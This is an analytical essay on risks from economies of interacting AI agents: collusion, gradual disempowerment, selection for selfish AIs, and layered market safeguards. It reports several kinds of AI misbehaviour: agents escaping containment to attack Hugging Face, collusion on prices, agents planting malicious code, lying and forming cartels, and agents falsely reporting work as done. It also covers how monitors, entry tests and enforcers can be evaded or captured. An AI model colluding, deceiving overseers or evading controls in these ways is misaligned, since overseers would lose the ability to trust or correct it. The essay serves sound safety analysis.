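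The investigation was also a small test of AIs checking AIs. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. These reviewers often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues worried that this had made their picture of the attackers too charitable. They didn't catch a reviewer lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

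### How different are the agents?

Few agents in a real economy would be as alike as OpenAI's 1,200, but a few companies train most of the models that agents run on, and even models from different companies can be quite similar.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a poor sign for having AIs check one another, because people would most want the best models as watchers.

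Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Neither study shows that similar models will conspire. A judge can favour familiar-looking work without planning to, and two models with different goals can make the same algebra mistake. But a model that overlooks errors by similar models is of little use as a check on them, even if they aren't conspiring.

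Different instructions create some diversity among copies of a model. If one copy is buying electricity and another is selling it, they will usually haggle. But their shared tendencies matter more in situations their instructions don't cover. If training has made the model inclined to help its peers, both the buyer and the seller have that inclination.

Suppose the hundred AIs in the example are four models with twenty-five copies each, and all copies of a model want the same thing and make the same choice. A model considering the plot now needs only three others to stay quiet, instead of ninety-nine. The chance that all three do is about 86%, so joining is worth about 21% of everything, up from 0.006%. People would have to offer each model about a fifth of the world to be sure that one reports the plot.

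The power station's checker might be less likely to side with the designer if it came from a company that used different data and training methods. But if one model is clearly better than the rest, the owners of the designer and the checker both have good reason to choose it.

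## Could competition push humans aside without any AI seizing power?

People could lose their electricity even if the AIs never collude and each one pays for the power it uses, keeps its contracts and reports any AI that breaks the law. Data centres might pay ten times as much for electricity as a town could afford. The owners of power stations, or the AIs managing the stations for them, would then have good reason to sell to the data centres.

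Kulveit and colleagues call the general process *gradual disempowerment*. They explain why it might happen by first considering why economies and governments serve people as well as they do now.

### Why institutions have needed people

People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think firms' and states' dependence on human work is a less visible but more important influence. In the United States, for over a century, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The economy is mostly people making things for other people, who can afford them because they do useful work themselves.

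Governments depend on people in similar ways. A state that lives on taxes does better when its citizens are educated and productive. Rulers also recruit their soldiers and police from the population, so they can't treat it too badly. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on taxes from AI profits to have the same weak incentive to look after its citizens. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so much may depend on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

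Even harmful ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after it had no human followers left.

People could give up this influence through a series of sensible decisions. For example, once competition has pushed steel companies to let AIs choose their suppliers, students have less reason to spend years learning how to do it, so human skills decline before AIs have fully replaced human workers.

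In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but control an ever smaller part of the economy. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AIs outbid people for land and energy, so many people can't afford food even though entertainment is nearly free.

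Governments could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. They think redistribution could still be useful, but it would leave people's living standards dependent on the state's goodwill.

### A disaster with no culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about how this could end in extinction. Companies buy software that advises their managers and soon does the managers' jobs. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Critch calls this network the *Production Web*.

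The companies supply people with plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against their long-term interests, people rely on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

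Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies. Those countries boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading everyone to eat somewhere else may be easier than stopping one person from going. Aligning one company's AI might similarly change little if a less scrupulous rival took its customers. Critch thinks people need both to give AIs strong preferences against pushing humans aside and to reduce the competitive pressure.

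One reader considers the post among the most important on AI risk but doubts that the economy would adopt every efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

Ownership is another difficulty for the story. An automated company that really served its human shareholders would have reason not to poison their water. It might do so anyway if it kept all the profit while its shareholders suffered only a tiny part of the damage, but governments have dealt with such problems before. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, competing countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that industry could find affordable substitutes, and there may be no equally cheap substitute for letting AIs run a company.

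### Selection among AIs

The companies in Critch's scenario have poor aims from early on. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition would favour AIs with poor aims even if many developers started with good ones.

Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and some types spread faster than others. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks AIs will meet all three conditions. He calls an AI *selfish* if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

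For example, one company might tell its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The AI with the looser instruction has more options, so unless the penalties are high enough, it will tend to earn more. Other companies will then copy that instruction.

A small difference in growth can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose helpful AIs spend some of their effort on human interests, and their resources grow by 4% each period. Selfish AIs spend none, and their resources grow by 5%. The selfish AIs start with 1% of all resources and the helpful AIs with the other 99%.

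The ratio of selfish to helpful resources grows by a factor of 1.05/1.04, or about 1.0096, each period. The two groups have equal resources after n periods if (1.05/1.04)^n = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05/1.04), or about 480.

| Periods | Selfish AIs' share | If a period is a year | If it is a month | If it is a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Start | Start | Start |
| 240 | 9% | 240 years | 20 years | 5 years |
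| 480 | 50% | 480 years | 40 years | 9 years |
| 720 | 91% | 720 years | 60 years | 14 years |
| 960 | 99% | 960 years | 80 years | 18 years |

The danger therefore depends heavily on how long a period lasts. If a period were the three to six months that companies now take to train a new model, the selfish AIs would need 120 to 240 years to reach half, which would leave plenty of time to notice and respond. But Hendrycks warns that AIs designing their own successors could produce many generations within minutes.

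A rule reverses the result if it lowers the selfish AIs' growth by more than one percentage point. If a tax lowers it by 1.5 points, they grow by 3.5% and their share halves roughly every 144 periods. If a rule lowers their growth by less than one point, their share still rises, but more slowly. The effect depends on how often the rule is enforced. A fine worth two points that the authorities collect 40% of the time lowers growth by 0.8 points on average, so the selfish AIs' share still reaches half after about 2,400 periods.

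An AI that cares about people might also avoid the problem by putting everything into growth now and helping people later, so that it grows as fast as a selfish AI. But people would still need food in the meantime, and they couldn't easily tell the two AIs apart.

The example also shows how people could prosper while losing control. After 480 periods, the helpful AIs have about 150 million times the resources they started with, so people could be very rich even though half of all resources belong to AIs that ignore them. But the Earth can't supply 150 million times as much land or energy. Once growth reached those limits, selfish AIs could expand only by taking resources that someone else was using.

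### Hanson's reply, and whether owners would keep their share

Hanson doesn't think losing control to strange successors is unique to AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he points out that human cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would give our descendants very different values from ours even if nobody built AI. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AIs are literally our descendants too, and that people are wrong to react to them as if they were invading aliens.

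That might persuade someone who mainly fears that the future will be strange, but it is much less comforting to someone who expects to live to see it. A commenter on the earlier post noted that Hanson hadn't listed "all humans die" among the differences between the scenarios. Hanson's answer is that older minds might be allowed to retire on their investments, as in his argument about shared law, but he calls this "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate.

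In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge doubts that owning capital would keep humans in charge. He compares human owners to the landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when new industries needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had become minor players, in many countries without a violent revolution. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and landowners knew much less than industrialists about what a factory could earn. Many businesses also grew from a small loan by reinvesting their profits, so outside investors never got a large share.

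Millidge argues that even small losses of ownership to AIs add up. If people start out owning everything and 1% of their share passes to AIs in each round of growth, they own half after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners today keep less than half of the value that growth creates, so people could lose their share much faster than that. Even so, he expects most people to live much better than they do now, possibly for centuries.

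In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought disputes that wealth would pass from people to AIs. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could own factories, but an AI can take a share of the economy only if it can own things. Davidson doesn't see why competition would require AIs to own anything, since a person could let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, the supply of new AIs might drive those wages down, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people, which is bad for almost everyone else but is a different problem from humanity as a whole losing control.

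If Davidson is right, Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property has a serious drawback, because AI ownership is what would let the human share dwindle.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. In these accounts, he says, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have fought over new technologies throughout history. He quotes a historian who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

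Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of being replaced by AI could cause major conflict long before AIs can replace everyone. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but who would win remains unclear. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that companies made rich by automation would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

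Davidson thinks the people at the top would have the motive and the means to stop the process. Only a few dozen people run the few leading states and AI companies, and they don't want to lose control. If their AIs were aligned, the AIs could warn them truthfully, help them negotiate limits on competition and check that everyone kept to the agreement. Ordinary citizens could have AIs that represented their political interests. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that people have time to study a slow problem and respond to it.

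*Also very rough response*, a reply to Davidson, asks whom these AIs would be aligned to. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping whatever the AIs decide. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. In practice, an AI that obeys the government and the law might also correctly warn a citizen that people are losing power, but refuse to help organise the illegal strike that could change this.

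Davidson also tried to build the strongest case for the threat, and found it stronger than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose AIs don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. Owners who let their AIs pursue worthless projects on the side gain an advantage over more careful owners, and start to defend those projects as good in themselves. Most customers prefer AIs that play down the danger. Careful investors have to use the same flawed AIs to keep up, and the number of such investors shrinks.

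He doubts that such halfway alignment would last, because people would also have millions of AIs work on improving it. But in this version, people choose their own decline at each step, so they might not ask for better alignment.

### What researchers have measured

No study has measured gradual disempowerment as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military AI, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would show whether the process had started.

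*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a narrower study, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where Claude might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or act for them in ways that didn't fit their values. For instance, some users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent what Claude wrote. A few later regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me".

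Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave ratings might explain the increase. Users also rated conversations with such cases more favorably than average.

Two members of the team had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they distinguish individual cases from the loss of human influence over whole economies and states. A person who lets an AI write their love letters can still vote and own shares. The ratings are more relevant to the larger argument, because companies that train AIs to please users could unintentionally make such behaviour more common. The ratings also fit Davidson's scenario, in which customers choose AIs that aren't good for them.

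The best evidence on selection comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

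The audiences weren't real people, and real people might eventually stop trusting a seller that lied to them. But the experiment does show that AIs can become more dishonest when developers reward them only for success.

### Would built-in values survive the competition?

El and Zou's result is a problem for anyone who hopes to give AIs good values and then release them into a market. The owner of an honest AI could retrain it to sell more, or customers could switch to one that already does. An AI that protected its values from retraining, as Yudkowsky wants a Friendly AI to do, could still lose customers this way.

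Yudkowsky's preferred outcome, a Friendly singleton, avoids this objection. It would have no rivals, so it could devote any amount of resources to people without falling behind. But its makers would have only one chance to get its values right.

Millidge thinks a main advantage of a multipolar world is that people get repeated attempts at alignment. If the first advanced AI turns out badly, people can learn from it and build a better one, which may soon overtake it. He points out that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen anything like it. After a few years of trial and error on earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

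If each generation of AIs independently has a 20% chance of turning out well, ten generations have an 89% chance of including at least one good one. But that generation still has to spread. If it starts with 1% of resources and grows by 4% while its selfish predecessors grow by 5%, its share will shrink, and the ten attempts will have achieved very little. Millidge himself worries that competition, or random changes in what AIs believe, could turn a well-aligned population into a badly aligned one.

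So the outcome depends heavily on how much growth an AI gives up by being good to people. If being good slowed its growth by only a tenth of a percentage point per period, selfish AIs would need about 4,800 periods to go from a 1% share to half, and a very small tax would stop them. Good values might even be an advantage if customers would pay extra for an AI they could trust. Sellers with a reputation for honesty often do well, but only where buyers can find out who is honest.

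## What would have to be built for an agent economy to stay safe?

Buyers can find out who is honest only if somebody keeps records, checks them and stops cheats from coming back under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues have worked out what this might require in a world full of AI agents.

They start from the hypothesis that a network of narrower agents may reach general intelligence before any single agent does, which they call the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, a customer wants a financial analysis. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

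Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of specialized agents to form because the best models cost too much for most jobs. Cheaper specialists will find customers and can hire one another for whatever they can't do themselves. A network might reach AGI without anyone noticing, because the last step could be a better program for dividing work among existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore watch for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

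Their example is dated, since one leading model can now search, read filings and run code by itself. The evidence on whether teams can do more than their members is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they did about equally well for the amount of text they processed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both sets, so most of the flaws the team found were ones the separate agents had not found.

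In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments, and each agent knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36% of the time.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the groups that chose the wrong investment. In *conflict*, agents with different goals obstruct or harm one another. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

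Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began locking one another out and planting malicious code, sometimes disguised as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. Anthropic also found collusion among three to eight sellers, who agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel and still matched one another's prices to the penny without one.

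Preventing one type of failure can encourage another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that training agents to cooperate may make them more willing to join a harmful group. Training them to resist exploitation can make them ruthless. After Anthropic trained Claude this way, it lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a simulated vending business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped that training from a later model.

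### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers.

| Layer | Main devices | Harm they should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Few, guarded connections to the outside world; a registered legal owner for every agent; permanent records; deposits; automatic halts | Escape, anonymous fraud and sudden chain reactions |
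| **Baseline safety of each agent** | Tests before entry; a reliable off switch; training on human preferences | Agents that are easy to hijack, hard to stop or badly motivated |
| **Monitoring and oversight** | Live tracking; independent human investigators; practice attacks | Secret collusion and harms that nobody wrote a rule for |
| **Regulation** | Liability for owners; insurance; limits on concentrated computing power; international standards | Owners who profit from harm, monopolies and havens for unsafe agents |

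The automatic halts resemble those on stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. Another safeguard charges agents for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% repetition, because this makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Overseers would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret so that agents couldn't deliberately stay just below them.

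Tomašev and colleagues accept that the layers, like watchers, must not share most of their weaknesses. If each of the four layers independently missed a fifth of attempted crimes, only about one in 600 would get past them all.

### One dishonest agent

Suppose the steel company's AI tries to join this market to take electricity without paying for it. It first has to pass the entry tests. These may catch an AI that hides its aim poorly, but one that recognises tests can behave well until they are over.

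Once inside, the AI tries to break into the power station's control system. The market has registered it as a buyer, and buyers have no access to those controls, so the software rejects the request. This safeguard works even if every other agent is dishonest, provided the software is secure.

The rules allow the AI to send messages, so it then offers the station's scheduling agent a bribe to record the delivery as a free test. An honest scheduling agent would refuse and report the offer, but a dishonest one would accept, and the permanent record would then contain a false entry that nobody could change. Reputation scores wouldn't help, because the two agents would rate each other highly.

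The steel company's AI has also paid a deposit, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously. Another AI may check that each side has kept its contract before any money moves. Both safeguards require the AI making the judgment to be honest. Live monitoring could reveal that electricity was leaving the station without payment, but AIs would also have to do much of the monitoring, since people couldn't follow so many transactions.

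If human investigators eventually discover the theft, the station's owner can sue the steel company, because the register links each agent to a legal owner. No AI has to be honest for this to work, but the investigators must be able to understand the evidence, and the company must be somewhere a court can reach.

So access controls and owner liability would still protect people if most agents were dishonest, but reputation, AI judges and AI monitors wouldn't. Those last three come closest to agents keeping one another in check.

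### Dividing the power

The bribe is worth paying partly because the same scheduling agent can release the electricity and record the reason for doing so. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes giving such jobs to different systems. After humans choose a plan with help from AI critics, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps. Separate systems would check budgets, deadlines and legal compliance, and report to people.

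Drexler compares this to how large organisations already work. In his arrangement humans make the important choices, whereas in the market Tomašev and colleagues describe, agents make most of their own deals and humans step in when something looks wrong.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) borrows the separation of powers from constitutional government. Ruan objects that today's agents often plan their work, carry it out and judge whether they did it properly. In one study Ruan cites, agents reported tasks as complete when the computer's state contradicted their reports. Under Ruan's proposal, one branch sets the limits of a job, a second does the work, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it.

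Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes a digital token and a blockchain for running such a system. Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design for cross-border payments rather than a test. Separating the three branches would also provide little protection if they all ran on copies of one model.

### What happened in simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test how well agents would buy and sell for people. Up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents, for example to order a particular Mexican meal from a restaurant with live music. When the software showed each customer's agent the top three matches, the best models came close to the ideal result.

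The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and they rarely compared offers. The first offer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones, so a business gained more by answering fast than by improving its food. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then had some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews or hiding instructions to the customer's AI in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Newer models may do better. Anthropic tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which lied. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time however often that source lied, while Sonnet models fell to 62%.

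*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways to deal with cheats. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated, until there were 16 of them among 34 agents. Each score is the average benefit to an honest agent over the whole run.

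| What agents could use, besides talking | Score |
|---|---|
| A neutral go-between that completes both halves of a trade | 1,556 |
| Reputation scores and the freedom to change trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator that automatically fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breaking them | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores alone | 1,105 |
| A court that hears complaints | 852 |
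| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and chance could explain the smaller differences. In a later test, a group of cheats told to sabotage the market somehow raised the honest agents' score by 14%. But the results for the go-between and the court differed by much more than that. The go-between was free and made cheating impossible for any pair of agents that both used it. Victims had to pay a fee to complain to the court and risked a fine if they lost, so they seldom complained. Agents that could pay to punish a cheat had reason to leave the expense to someone else.

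### When do penalties work?

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) respond to DeepMind's call for work on governing groups of agents. They argue that developers should focus less on training agents to obey and more on creating conditions in which obeying is an agent's best option.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of AI firms that could collude by dividing up products between them. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without rules. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. When a program watched the market and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

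Those firms wanted profit, so fines mattered to them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied a different sort of agent in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They simulated a town of ten agents running Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in which agents could punch, threaten, rob or commit arson. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes. A tamper-proof record let the system prove 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses.

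With better proof, nine of the ten agents committed 11 crimes in total instead of 28. The tenth, Anchor, had instructions to create "productive conflict" and committed 86% of all the crimes. It received 54 of the 57 punishments but usually offended again within about an hour of simulated time, and it treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

The punishments were too weak to deter even an agent that cared about losing influence points. A typical threat gained the offender 80 points, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the average penalty per crime was at most about 70 points. Even if every report had been proven, they would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make threats a net loss. No level of reporting would deter an agent that doesn't care about losing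 points.

When the software blocked the four harmful actions, no crimes took place. Like the access controls at the power station, this protection still let agents lie to and manipulate one another in permitted messages.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the enforcement system. When that organisation was honest, there were again no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes. It rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other organisations' agents. Nobody could cheat this way when every organisation checked each action itself.

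Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested their own product and didn't let the agents attack it. Still, the result supports a warning from Tomašev and colleagues. The market they describe needs some central machinery for registering, judging and halting agents, and they fear that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture this machinery and use it against everyone else.

### How much this resembles an open economy

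Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to be individually aligned, and Anchor shows one reason why. Fines and lost deposits restrain only agents that want what the market can take away. The market also depends on agents that will judge contracts and report crimes honestly even when lying would pay better. The plan therefore offers little support for the hope that good rules could make values unnecessary.

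Their market is also very different from the economy Hanson and Brin describe, where AIs own things, compete freely and deal directly with people. Tomašev and colleagues would separate agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Because power stations are critical infrastructure, a completely sealed market would prevent the steel company's AI from buying electricity as well as stealing it.

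They call this the *leakage problem*. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do this is also a possible way out. They suggest a partly sealed market in which people approve actions with real consequences, though they admit that agents might overwhelm or manipulate those people. If checking a purchase took two minutes, a million purchases a day would require about 4,000 full-time staff, and a billion would require about four million, most of whom would probably stop reading carefully.

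### Who would pay, and who would stay outside?

Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Suppose a job costs $100 with an unchecked agent and $105 with a checked one. The customer saves $5 by choosing the unchecked agent, even if it does an average of $20 of damage to other people.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. That could work when the customer would suffer the damage. For example, a power station's owner has good reason to pay for a trustworthy scheduling agent. But if the damage would fall on strangers, it won't work unless the law makes the agent's owner pay for the harm or insure against it. Insurers could then charge the owners of careless agents more, although Tomašev and colleagues concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in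 advance.

Somebody must also pay for the investigators, judges and records. Ng and Shen's results suggest that charging victims is a bad idea. Tomašev and colleagues consider a tiny tax on every transaction between agents, mainly to discourage spam. The revenue could also pay for enforcement.

None of these safeguards binds an agent that never joins the market. Members could refuse to trade with unregistered agents, which would hurt an honest business but not an AI that plans to steal. Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable model outside the market, and a country could attract business by not checking the agents it hosts. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements to close such havens, but these would take years to negotiate and would need ways to verify compliance.

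Even agents meant to be contained can escape, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. A power station would therefore need security that could withstand an AI with no deposit to lose and no owner to sue. The station's owner would have to pay for this security as well as for the market.
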